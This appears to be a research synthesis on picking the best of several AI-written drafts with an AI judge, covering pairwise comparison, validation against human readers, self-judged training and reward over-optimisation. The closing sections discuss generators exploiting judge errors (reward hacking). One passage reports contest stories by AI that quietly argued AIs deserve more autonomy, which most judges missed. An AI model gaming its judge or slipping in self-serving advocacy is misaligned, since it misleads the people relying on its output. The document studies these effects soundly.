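Comparing every pair of sixteen drafts takes 120 calls to the judge, or 240 if it sees each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that showing both orders reduced order bias more than choosing the order at random, at least with the stronger judge. If the two verdicts conflict, each draft can get half a win.

| Method | Comparisons for 16 drafts | Calls | Main weakness |
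|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, both orders | 120 | 240 | Cost grows with the square of the pool |
| Ten opponents each, first in half | 80 | 80 | Some pairs never meet |
| Inserting drafts into a ranking one by one, both orders | at most 49 | at most 98 | An early error can misplace a draft |
| Knockout, both orders | 15 | 30 | One bad verdict can eliminate the best draft |

The judge can rank drafts by inserting them one at a time. It compares each new draft with the middle draft in the current ranking, then with the middle draft of the half where the new one belongs, and so on. The number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of drafts. Xu and colleagues used a similar method to add models to a leaderboard, and report that it performed almost as well as comparing every pair. But each of their comparisons between models averaged over many prompts, so it was much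 less noisy than a single verdict on two essays.

A knockout needs even fewer comparisons, but it is riskier. If the best draft has a 75% chance of winning each match, it wins all four rounds only about 32% of the time. If every draft is compared with every other, the best one can lose a few comparisons and still finish first.

With sixteen drafts, comparing every pair is usually practical. Methods that need fewer comparisons matter more for pools of hundreds, where a sensible compromise is to score every draft once, discard the clearly bad ones, and compare the rest in pairs. The first cut should be generous, because an excellent draft and a mediocre one can get the same crude score.

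### What to put in the rubric

A rubric defines what the judge should count as good. For the voting essays, some criteria work best as pass or fail, such as whether the draft answers the question and whether its turnout figures match a fact sheet. Others, such as the worth of the main idea, require comparing drafts. Adding up marks for separate criteria makes the verdict easier to inspect, but it also fixes how much polish can make up for a dull idea. Someone who wants one memorable essay may prefer that the judge consider each criterion and then give an overall verdict.

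A judge may not follow its rubric. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to assess only formatting and not to let length influence them, but the judges still favoured wordier and more confident answers. A rubric also doesn't fix the problems of marking essays one at a time. In the bioscience study reported by Times Higher Education, the ChatGPT models marked too generously even though they had seven assessment criteria.

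The prompt's wording can also change the winner. Yagubyan compared two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict differed in 25% of the cases tested. Testing different rubrics is therefore worthwhile. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts by hand. One listed imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, another gave almost no guidance, and others asked the judge to predict Reddit upvotes. They tried the prompts on 500 pairs from outside the test set and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Automatic prompt-rewriting software did worse than their handwritten prompts.

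### Averaging different judges

Averaging several judges cancels out the errors they don't share. If k judges have equally large errors with variance v², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, the error variance of their average is

v² × (c + (1 − c)/k).

Suppose each judge's within-prompt correlation with true quality is 0.5. Averaging three judges raises this to about 0.71 if their errors are uncorrelated, 0.58 if their errors correlate at 0.5, and 0.51 if they correlate at 0.9. This may be why Philosophy bear gained from averaging two models while Corsi and colleagues, whose three models tended to make the same mistakes, gained little. Asking one model the same question three times is usually closer to the 0.9 case.

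Judges from different companies are a reasonable choice, though they may still make the same errors. *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models rate text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. This bias favours no particular draft if one model wrote all sixteen, but it could decide the winner if several models wrote them. The judges' scores also need a common scale before averaging, or a judge that uses marks from 2 to 9 will count for more than one that uses only 6 to 8.

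### Trained judges and prompted ones

A trained reward model can avoid some of the problems with formats. It gives each essay a single fine-grained score, so ties are rare and the verdicts can't be circular.

The best trained judges beat every prompted model on LitBench's Reddit stories, but they needed good training pairs. Fein and colleagues also trained small judges on about 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs, and these levelled off at about 65% and 70%, below the best prompted model. Few people running an essay search have tens of thousands of clean comparisons from the right readers. Since the LitBench-trained judge was close to guessing on material that included AI text, a prompted model is probably the better starting point for AI drafts. Someone with a large archive of editorial decisions about similar writing has more reason to train a judge.

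### Should the judge reason first?

Evidence from creative writing is mixed on whether the judge should discuss both drafts before it picks one. Fein and colleagues trained some judges to answer with a single letter and others to write an explanation first, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. The explaining judges reached 72%, compared with 78% for the best judges that answered directly. The gap narrowed with larger models, and explaining judges eventually reached 74%.

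This is evidence against training a judge to imitate another model's explanations. It doesn't show that a prompted judge should answer at once, because all the prompted judges in the study explained their choices before answering. Among those, DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, did only about one percentage point better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But on the Writing Quality Benchmark, the reasoning model o3 did far better than GPT-4o, though the two models differ in other ways too. These models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of reasoning.

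Fein and colleagues also found that judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. With sixteen drafts, it is easy to run the judge both ways and see which version agrees better with a human reader.

### Whether benchmark scores predict good picks

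*RewardBench 2* offers some support for choosing the top model on a leaderboard as the judge. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge must find one good answer among four. To test whether the scores predict useful choices, each reward model also chose from sixteen answers to prompts from seven other tests. The scores correlated strongly with these best-of-n results, but only one of the seven tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses open-ended instructions without checkable answers.

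The researchers deliberately used a weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers. When they tried stronger models, too many of the sixteen answers were right, and a judge's results on one test no longer predicted its results on another. Choosing among sixteen competent essays poses much the same problem. The benchmark's section on staying on topic, which is probably the closest to essay writing, also predicted best-of-n results less well than the section on factual accuracy. A low score is a good reason to avoid a judge, but a small lead among the top scorers is weak evidence that a judge will choose better essays.

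Benchmark scores were even less useful for choosing a judge to train a model against. One reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark and did very well at best-of-16 selection, but a model trained on its scores reached 54.5 across other tests, barely above its starting score of 54.1. Several judges with lower benchmark scores, built on the same model as the writer and trained on similar prompts, raised the writer's score to about 60.

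### Checking the judge on the actual pool

The most relevant test of a judge uses the essays it will rank. Research Schools Network, which promotes evidence-based teaching in England, reports that No More Marking's AI agreed with teachers 77% of the time in a history trial, below the typical 85%. The University of Cambridge warns against treating results from one university as evidence about another.

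A small search can copy No More Marking's procedure. People make 10% of the comparisons, which is enough for them to see every essay twice. The company then counts each human choice as agreement if the chosen piece has the higher score on the mostly AI-made scale. Schools Week reports that a head of department at one school spent 72 minutes on comparisons that validated the AI's decisions on 269 pupils' work.

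For sixteen drafts of 900 words, the check could go like this:

1. Before seeing the judge's ranking, a person reads the drafts, which takes about an hour, and compares at least thirty random pairs without knowing which prompt or model produced each draft.
2. The judge ranks the drafts without using any of the human comparisons, and the person counts how often the two agree.
3. A second reader compares the same pairs. If the two readers agree on only 70%, a judge that agrees with either of them 68% of the time is doing about as well as another reader would.
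4. The person also counts how often the longer draft won. If "pick the longer one" does as well as the judge, the judge may not be adding much.
5. Anyone trying several rubrics or models chooses among them with half the comparisons and tests the chosen one on the other half. Otherwise the best of ten versions may simply be the luckiest.

Thirty human comparisons are enough to detect a useless judge but too few to show which of two decent judges is better. If a judge agrees with 21 of the 30, its true agreement rate could be from about 52% to 83%, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger than that because the same drafts appear in several pairs. With a hundred comparisons and the same 70% agreement, the range would still be about 60% to 78%. It makes sense to use any extra human comparisons on the judge's top few drafts, since the final choice depends on them.

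### When no draft is good enough

Best-of-n always returns a draft, even if all sixteen are bad. Pairwise comparisons can't detect that they are all bad, because they only measure how good the drafts are relative to each other. Doubling every essay's Bradley-Terry strength, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, deal with this by letting the people who compare answers reject them all. They give rejection a score of 0 and each answer y a score R(y), so that with J answers on offer,

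P(choose yᵢ) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / (1 + exp(R(y₁)) + … + exp(R(y_J))).

An answer with a score above 0 is more likely to be chosen than rejection, so it counts as acceptable.

A fixed cut-off at 0 becomes less safe as the pool grows, because each extra draft is another chance for a bad one to get a lucky score. Suppose a model almost never writes an acceptable essay on some difficult question, and the judge correctly scores 95% of its drafts below 0. The chance that at least one of sixteen scores above 0 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold τ with n, so that

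F(τ)ⁿ = F(0),

where F(t) is the share of drafts on such difficult prompts that score below t. In the example, the winner of sixteen would have to score above about 99.7% of those drafts, which brings the chance of a lucky pass back down to 5%.

In their experiment, the number of unacceptable answers that the judge accepted rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32. Splitting the 32 into two batches of sixteen and using the rising thresholds cut this to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The system can also stop after the first batch if a draft passes. But the task was very simple. A tiny model wrote film reviews, "good" meant positive in sentiment, and a program simulated the human choices. The experiment supports the argument about luck, but it can't show what threshold to use for essays.

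Without training a new judge, someone can get a similar effect by adding a few published essays that they consider only just good enough. The judge compares its favourite draft with each of them in both orders, and the search returns nothing unless the draft wins clearly. Several such essays are better than one, because Xu and colleagues found that rankings based on a single fixed opponent changed with the opponent. The bar should be higher for the best of a thousand drafts than for the best of sixteen. If nothing passes, the money is probably better spent on a new prompt or a different generator than on another sixteen drafts of the same kind.

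## Does selection by an AI judge yield better writing?

In three experiments, a judge chose among AI-written drafts and separate assessors evaluated the choice. Selection helped in all three. The gain was clear when professional writers ranked short edited passages, but small when ordinary readers compared whole stories. The third experiment used another AI model as the assessor. None of the experiments used full-length essays, though one included short non-fiction pieces.

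### Choosing among twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues had their judge choose among edits of one draft instead of among separate drafts. They used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written passages of 150 to 400 words that trained writers had edited to remove faults such as clichés and redundancy. Each passage has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained both the generator and the judge on 1,000 of these passages. The generators were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which learned to edit a draft in three steps:

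1. List the phrases that could be better.
2. Write a replacement for each one.
3. Put the replacements into the draft.

The judge was WQRM, the small reward model that did best on the Writing Quality Benchmark. Its training data included four examples for each passage: a score for the original, a score for the edited version, and two comparisons of the versions, one in each order.

For the test, the untrained versions of the two models wrote 100 first drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The trained versions then produced twenty edits of each draft. WQRM scored them all, and Chakrabarty and colleagues discarded any edit that scored below its first draft. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text: the first draft, a random remaining edit, and the edit with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set.

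The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Ignoring ties, this means it won about 71% of its one-to-one comparisons with the other two versions. It ranked best in all three kinds of writing and for both models.

Most of this improvement came from the judge's choice of edit. The chosen edit ranked 0.51 places above a random edit by the same model, which ranked only 0.17 places above the unedited draft. The test probably understates the value of choosing, because the judge had already removed the edits it judged worst before the random one was drawn.

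Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the writers agreed with WQRM 66% of the time. This figure covers every pair in the rankings, including the random edit against the first draft, so it isn't the chosen edit's win rate. Agreement rose with the difference in scores, from 55% when two versions scored within half a point of each other to 80% when they were more than three points apart. If the top two drafts of an essay have nearly the same score, the judge's preference is therefore a weak guide to which one a writer would prefer.

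WQRM can detect small improvements. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied experts' edits to passages one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although WQRM had been trained only on passages with all the edits or none.

The experiment suited the judge unusually well. WQRM was trained on the same kind of edits that the generators were making. The people who made those training edits and the people who ranked the results both came from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. A judge trained this way should be good at detecting that one draft on compulsory voting has fewer clichés than another. It has been trained much less to detect that a draft's argument from consent doesn't work, a flaw that replacing phrases wouldn't fix. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that even the improved passages are nowhere near expert quality.

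### The best and worst of 64 stories

Fein and colleagues tested selection among complete stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked them with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Then 46 crowd workers in the US and UK compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked. Between 10 and 13 people voted on each pair, and they chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

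Readers preferred the story the judge ranked best of 64 to the one it ranked worst only 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result, because a good ranking should make those two stories easy to tell apart. The test also didn't measure how the winner compares with an average story, which someone using best-of-64 needs to know. If readers' preference grows in proportion to the difference in the judge's scores, and an average story scores halfway between the best and the worst, the winner would beat an average story roughly 53% of the time.

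The margin of error on the 56.4% would be about 5 percentage points either way if every vote were independent. Votes on the same pair of stories aren't independent, so the real margin is probably wider. The figure may also be low partly because readers' tastes differ. If half the readers like jokes and half like sad endings, a funny story won't get many more than half the votes, however well the judge chose.

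The preprint of the same study gives slightly different figures, 57% for the favourite and 41% for the other story. In it, Fein and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and its choices did no better than chance. Claude had agreed with Reddit voters on 73% of pairs of human stories, so its skill at ranking human stories didn't carry over to AI ones. The trained judge also lost much of its accuracy on AI stories, which fits its near-random results on the parts of the Writing Quality Benchmark that include AI text.

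Selection may have worked so much better for Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly because their judge had trained on AI prose and its typical faults, while Fein and colleagues' judge had trained on what makes one Redditor's story more popular than another's. The experiments also used different readers and combined the votes differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When another AI assesses the choice

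Motwani and colleagues had two small open models, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (8 billion), choose among their own short stories by pairwise comparison. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others for the same prompt.

The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from. The win rate rose with the number of stories, and the 8B model gained more than the 4B model at every pool size. The test can't show whether the 8B model gained more because it is a better judge or because its stories vary more in quality.

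Because GPT-5.2 was the assessor, the experiment shows that the small models' choices agree with a much stronger model's judgments. This is still informative, because the small models' choices could easily have been no better than random, and earlier tests of models picking from their own answers mostly found tiny gains or none. But human readers might not have agreed with GPT-5.2. If all three models favor the same overwrought metaphors, selection could make the stories worse even as GPT-5.2 rates them better.

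Human and AI opinions diverged in the 2026 Unslop contest for AI-written fiction, where ChatGPT gave high praise and The Common Reader was lukewarm. The contest was meant to produce something better than the five thousand AI-generated novels about friendly AI that Hyperstition had just released, which the Substack newsletter *Machining Friction* did not find very gripping. The difference in verdicts is only an anecdote, since the human critic had just started reading and thought that much human fiction was no better. Gwern was somewhat kinder, writing that the best entries were worth the time and might be worth rereading after careful editing.

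The contest also shows a fault that selection can't easily remove. networked's Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* quotes Gwern's observation that many of the stories were subtle allegories about AI, usually about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy. Most of the judges didn't notice this while reading the semifinalists. A reader who sees one such story has little reason to suspect a pattern. If nearly every draft in a pool has the same hidden theme, the winner will probably have it too, whoever chooses it.

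### Training a model on its own choices

Best-of-16 requires sixteen drafts for every essay. A model that learned from its choices might write something closer to the winning draft on the first try. Motwani and colleagues developed a method for this called Rubric Curriculum RL. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making outputs with high rewards more likely.

The method needs no human ratings and no stronger model. It works like this:

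1. The model in training writes eight stories for one prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs on a single criterion, such as whether the plot makes sense.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. The training algorithm makes stories with above-average rewards more likely and stories with below-average rewards less likely.
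5. After every 100 training steps, the judge gets a new criterion. The newest one counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally.

The first of the thirteen criteria is whether the story does what the prompt asked. The last is originality, which Motwani and colleagues put at the end to keep the model from writing stories that were more novel but less coherent. They chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on one criterion alone, the stories' overall quality peaked at about that point.

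Suppose that three criteria are in use. A story beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion, character, and beats three on plot and four on following the prompt. Its reward is

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7 ≈ 0.68.

The average reward in a group is always one half, since every win for one story is a loss for another. The model therefore can't raise its average reward with a trick that improves all eight stories' scores equally, and can learn only from the differences between them.

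### Why a gain from choosing can become a gain from training

Motwani and colleagues prove that if choosing between two drafts improves quality, a small training update will too. Let Q be a story's true quality and let R be the chance that it beats another story by the same model. In an idealised version of the training, each update multiplies the probability of every story by e^(βR) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number β sets the size of the update. When β is small, average quality changes by about

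β × Cov(Q, R).

This covariance turns out to be exactly half the gain from choosing between two drafts. Let G and V again be the expected quality of a single story and of the judge's pick, here from two. Each story in a pair contributes its quality times its chance of winning, so the average of Q × R is V/2. The average of R is ½, so

Cov(Q, R) = V/2 − G/2 = (V − G)/2.

The update therefore changes average quality by about (β/2) × (V − G). If V − G is zero, small updates don't improve the writing, and if it is negative, they make the writing worse.

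This result only covers a small update to the current model. As training continues, V − G can shrink because the model's stories become equally good, or because the remaining differences are too subtle for the judge. It can also turn negative if the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The theorem explains how training can start to work, but an experiment is needed to measure how far it gets.

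### How much the training helped

Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators compare stories by the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B. Each annotator judged 500 pairs in random order, without knowing which model had written which story. On average, they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories.

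The trained model's win rates on individual criteria ranged from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity, all lower than its overall win rate. Perhaps several modest improvements added up to a clearer overall preference.

This is the best evidence here that a model's judgement can improve its writing by human standards, because the only judge in training was a copy of the model. But Qwen3-4B is a very small model with a lot of room for improvement. When GPT-5.2 compared trained and untrained models of different sizes, the trained model's win rate rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Motwani and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will work even better on leading models. That could be right, but leading models are far larger than 14 billion parameters and may already meet most of the thirteen criteria.

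The benefit also depended on which model judged. On the Creative Writing v3 benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored each story separately against a rubric, the trained model averaged slightly lower than the original, at 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

### Which parts of the method matter

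Motwani and colleagues' method uses pairwise comparisons and adds criteria gradually. They compared it with Rubrics as Rewards, an approach by Gunjal and colleagues in which a judge gives each story an absolute score against the whole of a fixed rubric. Testing all four combinations of judging method and rubric type helps show which difference matters. GPT-5.2 was the judge in every column of the table. The first two columns of results give win rates against the untrained model, and the last gives a score out of 100, where the untrained model scored 77.0.

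| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | All at once (Rubrics as Rewards) | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Absolute scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Pairwise wins | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Pairwise wins | Added gradually (full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Switching from scores to comparisons helped on all three benchmarks. Adding the criteria gradually made little difference. When used with comparisons, it raised the FictionBench win rate by 4.3 points, but each run uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The judge votes seven times on each pair, which makes its verdicts steadier but doesn't increase the number of stories tested.

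Other runs suggest that chance has a large effect on the results. Motwani and colleagues repeated the full method with the criteria in three random orders. On FictionBench, these versions did as well as the original order or better, with win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%. On Creative Writing v3, their win rates were 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%. Either the order matters in a way nobody understands, or the same method can give quite different results from run to run.

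Motwani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for judging one criterion at a time. An overall verdict combines all the criteria, so it gives little information about any one of them. When the verdict is close, the information it gives about a criterion is proportional to the square of that criterion's weight. If thirteen criteria count equally, each has a weight of 1/13, so one close verdict gives about 1/169 as much information about a criterion as a separate comparison would. Yet training on overall comparisons worked nearly as well in practice. One likely reason is that a story with a better plot often has better characters too, so training on an overall verdict usually helps the model improve at both.

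The stronger case for adding criteria gradually is that the model can keep training for longer. Under Rubrics as Rewards, the win rate against the original model levelled off at around 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps, although the judge's scores kept rising. With the full method, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300. Motwani and colleagues tried nine learning rates for Rubrics as Rewards and only two for their own method, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the early plateau. But Rubrics as Rewards often uses a judge that is larger than the model in training, and with one, its win rate might have kept rising for longer.

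The full method also preserved more variety. Its final entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's word choices are, was 93% of the starting value, compared with 73% for Rubrics as Rewards. Variety matters when choosing the best of several drafts from a trained model. But unpredictable word choices don't guarantee that the stories differ in quality, and Motwani and colleagues didn't test training followed by selection.

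In the same experiment on health advice, however, absolute scores worked almost as well as comparisons, improving the model's score by 13.4% instead of 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues think this is because health criteria are easier to check, so the judge can score them consistently. For an essay on compulsory voting, an absolute score may be good enough for checking whether a draft gives the right fine for not voting in Australia, but judging its style probably calls for a comparison.

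Writing-Zero, by Jia and colleagues, also rewards a model through pairwise comparisons, but Motwani and colleagues note that it first has to train a separate judge using human preferences and a teacher model. Someone who already has good preference data might do better with such a judge than with a frozen copy of a small model. The table doesn't include results for Writing-Zero.

### Choosing or training

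Motwani and colleagues had people compare one story from the trained model with one from the original model. They didn't include a story picked from the original model by best-of-n selection, so the test doesn't show whether training yields better stories than selection does.

Training takes much more computation at the start. If each step uses one prompt, as in the published algorithm, 1,300 steps require 10,400 stories and about 255,000 comparisons, as many as about 2,100 best-of-16 searches that compare every pair. The 4B model took one to three days to train. Training could be worthwhile for a company that wants thousands of stories, but it makes no sense for someone who wants one essay. It also requires access to the model's weights, which the companies behind most leading models don't provide.

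### One draft from a stronger model

The simplest alternative to choosing among sixteen drafts is to get one draft from a better model. None of the three experiments had people compare these options at equal cost, but Motwani and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for small models.

In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, stories by the untrained Qwen3-4B beat stories by Qwen3-8B only 12.1% of the time. If the quality of each model's stories follows a bell curve with the same spread, the 8B model's average story is about 1.65 standard deviations better. By the gain formula, a perfect judge would need about 13 stories from the 4B model to close this gap, and a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 would need about 1,300. A story from the 8B model takes only about twice as much computation as one from the 4B model, so using the larger model takes far less computation than selecting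 among the smaller model's stories.

The estimate depends on GPT-5.2's judgments, and it would change if one model's stories varied more than the other's. But the difference in cost is large enough that the conclusion is probably right for these models. Training didn't fully close the gap either. The trained 4B model won 40.0% of its comparisons with the untrained 8B model and 27.9% with the 14B model. The original 4B model won only 1.8% against the 14B model, so training helped a lot, but the larger model is probably still the better choice for anyone who can run it.

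Someone who already uses the best model available cannot buy a stronger one, so choosing among drafts is one of the few ways left to spend more money on quality. Drafts from a second model of about the same strength could also add variety to the pool.

### Revising a draft or giving a better brief

The random edit in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what revision achieves by itself. It was a single revision of a single draft, and the writers ranked it only slightly above the original. The best of twenty revisions did much better, but it also took about twenty times as much computation to edit. A draft that the model revised repeatedly, or twenty new drafts, would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiment included neither.

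Revision and selection also fix different problems. A model revising an otherwise excellent essay can cut a weak paragraph, which a judge choosing between whole drafts can't do. But revising sentences won't help much if the essay's central idea is dull, and a search through other drafts might find a better one. It seems sensible to choose a draft first and then revise it, using the judge again to check that the revision is an improvement.

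Giving the model more of the content may also help. In another experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues had models write passages from short prompts, which averaged about 30 words, and from detailed prompts, which averaged about 180 words and supplied much of the content. With short prompts, the models' median scores from a retrained WQRM ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With detailed prompts, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 7.0. MFA students who worked from the same details scored 8.6.

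The gap between the students and the models may be exaggerated, because Chakrabarty and colleagues trained this judge to give high scores to published human prose. The benefit of the detailed prompts is more believable, since AI wrote the passages in both cases, though no person confirmed the scores. For an essay on compulsory voting, a detailed prompt would be a page of notes giving the main argument, the best objection and the evidence. Writing those notes is a large part of writing the essay, so this option takes the person more effort than a search does.

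### Letting a person choose

Someone who wants an essay for their own use could read all sixteen drafts and pick the one they like best. None of the three experiments compared an AI judge's choice with a person's choice from the same full pool, so they don't show how much quality is lost by leaving the choice to an AI.

Human judges are expensive, however, when the pool is large or the judges are experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $100 to rank ten sets of three passages, or about $3.33 per passage. At that rate, having one writer read all twenty edits of a single draft would cost about $67. A single expert's ranking also reflects personal taste. In Motwani and colleagues' human test, any two annotators agreed on only 77% to 85% of pairs, so a different annotator would sometimes have picked a different winner.

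An AI judge can narrow sixteen drafts to three or four for a person to read and choose from. This uses the judge where the score differences are large and its verdicts are more reliable, and leaves the close calls to the person. If each draft is 900 words, the person reads at most 3,600 words instead of 14,400. The person could also read one or two of the rejected drafts at random, in case one is better than anything on the shortlist.

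## What goes wrong when essays are optimised harder against the judge?

Drawing more drafts, or having a model keep revising a draft to raise its score, optimises the essay harder against the judge. A little of this usually produces a better essay, though the score overstates its quality. If the optimisation goes too far, the score can keep rising while the essay gets worse.

### Why the winner's score is too high

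As the gain formula showed, part of the winner's lead in score is luck, even if the judge's errors average to zero for every draft. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the correction for a simple case. If a score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with spreads s and v, then

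expected lead in quality = lead in score × s²/(s² + v²).

Suppose quality has a spread of one point and the judge's within-prompt correlation is 0.5. Then v is about 1.7 points, and only a quarter of any lead in score reflects higher quality. On a scale with no upper limit, the best of sixteen drafts scores about 3.5 points above the average draft but is only 0.9 points better in quality. The best of a thousand scores 6.5 points above average and is 1.6 points better. The bigger pool gives a better essay, but the judge overrates it by 4.9 points instead of 2.6.

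The top-scoring draft is still the one most likely to be the best, so this is no reason to draw fewer drafts. The problem arises when someone takes the score at face value, for example by comparing the winner's score from a large pool with the winner's score from a small one. Rho and Lee raise their pass mark as the pool grows for the same reason.

The curse is worse for drafts that the judge finds hard to assess. In the review contest experiment, the two Claude models disagreed most about strange essays. If the judge's errors are twice as large on strange drafts as on ordinary ones, only a thirteenth of a strange draft's lead is real, compared with a quarter for an ordinary draft. Strange drafts will then come first and last more often than they deserve to.

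### When a few errors are enormous

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, more drafts always help a little. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this may not hold if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Very large errors are still rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

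Kwa and colleagues write the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an error independent of V. They then study the average quality of essays that score above a threshold t. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as t rises. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, average quality falls back to that of an ordinary essay as t rises, because very high scores then come mostly from large errors.

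As a simplified example of how this would affect a search, suppose one draft in a thousand contains something, such as a line of formal notation, that earns it an enormous bonus from the judge. The size of the bonus varies so much that it outweighs every other difference between drafts, and the drafts that receive it are of average quality. The table compares the gain over a single draft when these bonus drafts are included and when they are not, again for a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of one point.

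| Drafts | Gain with bell-curve errors | Gain with rare, huge errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

Someone who tested this judge on sixteen drafts would almost certainly miss the problem, because a pool that small has only a 1.6% chance of containing one of the flawed drafts, compared with 63% for a pool of a thousand.

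Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models and mostly didn't find them. When the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by a small chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. An automatic search for high-scoring strings of text found no enormous scores either. This is reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality and that future judges may be different. The experiment also didn't include chat models judging with a rubric, and 16,000 ordinary texts are too few to show much about an error that occurs once in a million.

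Marking out of ten would limit any error to ten points, but it would not solve the problem, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a flawed draft gets 9.9 and an excellent one gets 9.5, the flawed draft wins. Kwa and colleagues do say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome when training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### A law for the rise and fall

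Gao and colleagues measured how strongly answers can be selected using a judge before their true quality falls. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to choose among a GPT-3 model's answers, and scored the chosen answers with the large reward model.

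They measured the strength of selection by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. If Q(y) is the chance that the generator writes essay y, and P(y) is the chance that y wins the search, then

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours essays that the generator seldom writes. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

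KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence can be calculated from the winner's position in the judge's ranking of everything the generator might write. Let u be the share of possible essays that rank below a given essay. For an ordinary draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, while for the winner of n drafts it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) for the winner, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

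Gao and colleagues found that true quality, relative to a single draft, followed

gain = d(a − bd), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the judge. For sixteen drafts, KL is 1.84 and d is 1.35. For a thousand, KL is 5.91 and d is 2.43. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and falls back to zero when d = a/b.

The number of drafts at the peak therefore depends on the judge. Drawing too few drafts loses less of the gain than drawing too many. If the gain peaks at sixteen drafts with a poor judge, drawing a thousand leaves only 37% of the peak gain, and by about 4,200 drafts the winner is no better than a random draft. If the gain peaks at a thousand drafts with a good judge, stopping at sixteen still gives 80% of the peak gain.

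The first term of the law, ad, resembles the gain formula from earlier, because e(n) is about 1.3 times d for pools of up to a thousand. The second term, −bd², is the damage from over-optimisation. As Gao and colleagues point out, independent bell-curve errors alone would never make true quality fall, so the judges must also have made worse kinds of error.

They settled on the law using pools of up to 1,000 and then checked it on pools of up to 60,000, so it was tested well beyond the data used to find it. Larger judges and more training data gave better results, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection but didn't over-optimise any sooner. The tasks were general instructions rather than essays, and all the models are small and old by current standards, so the shape of the law is more useful today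 than the specific values of a and b.

### What later theory changed

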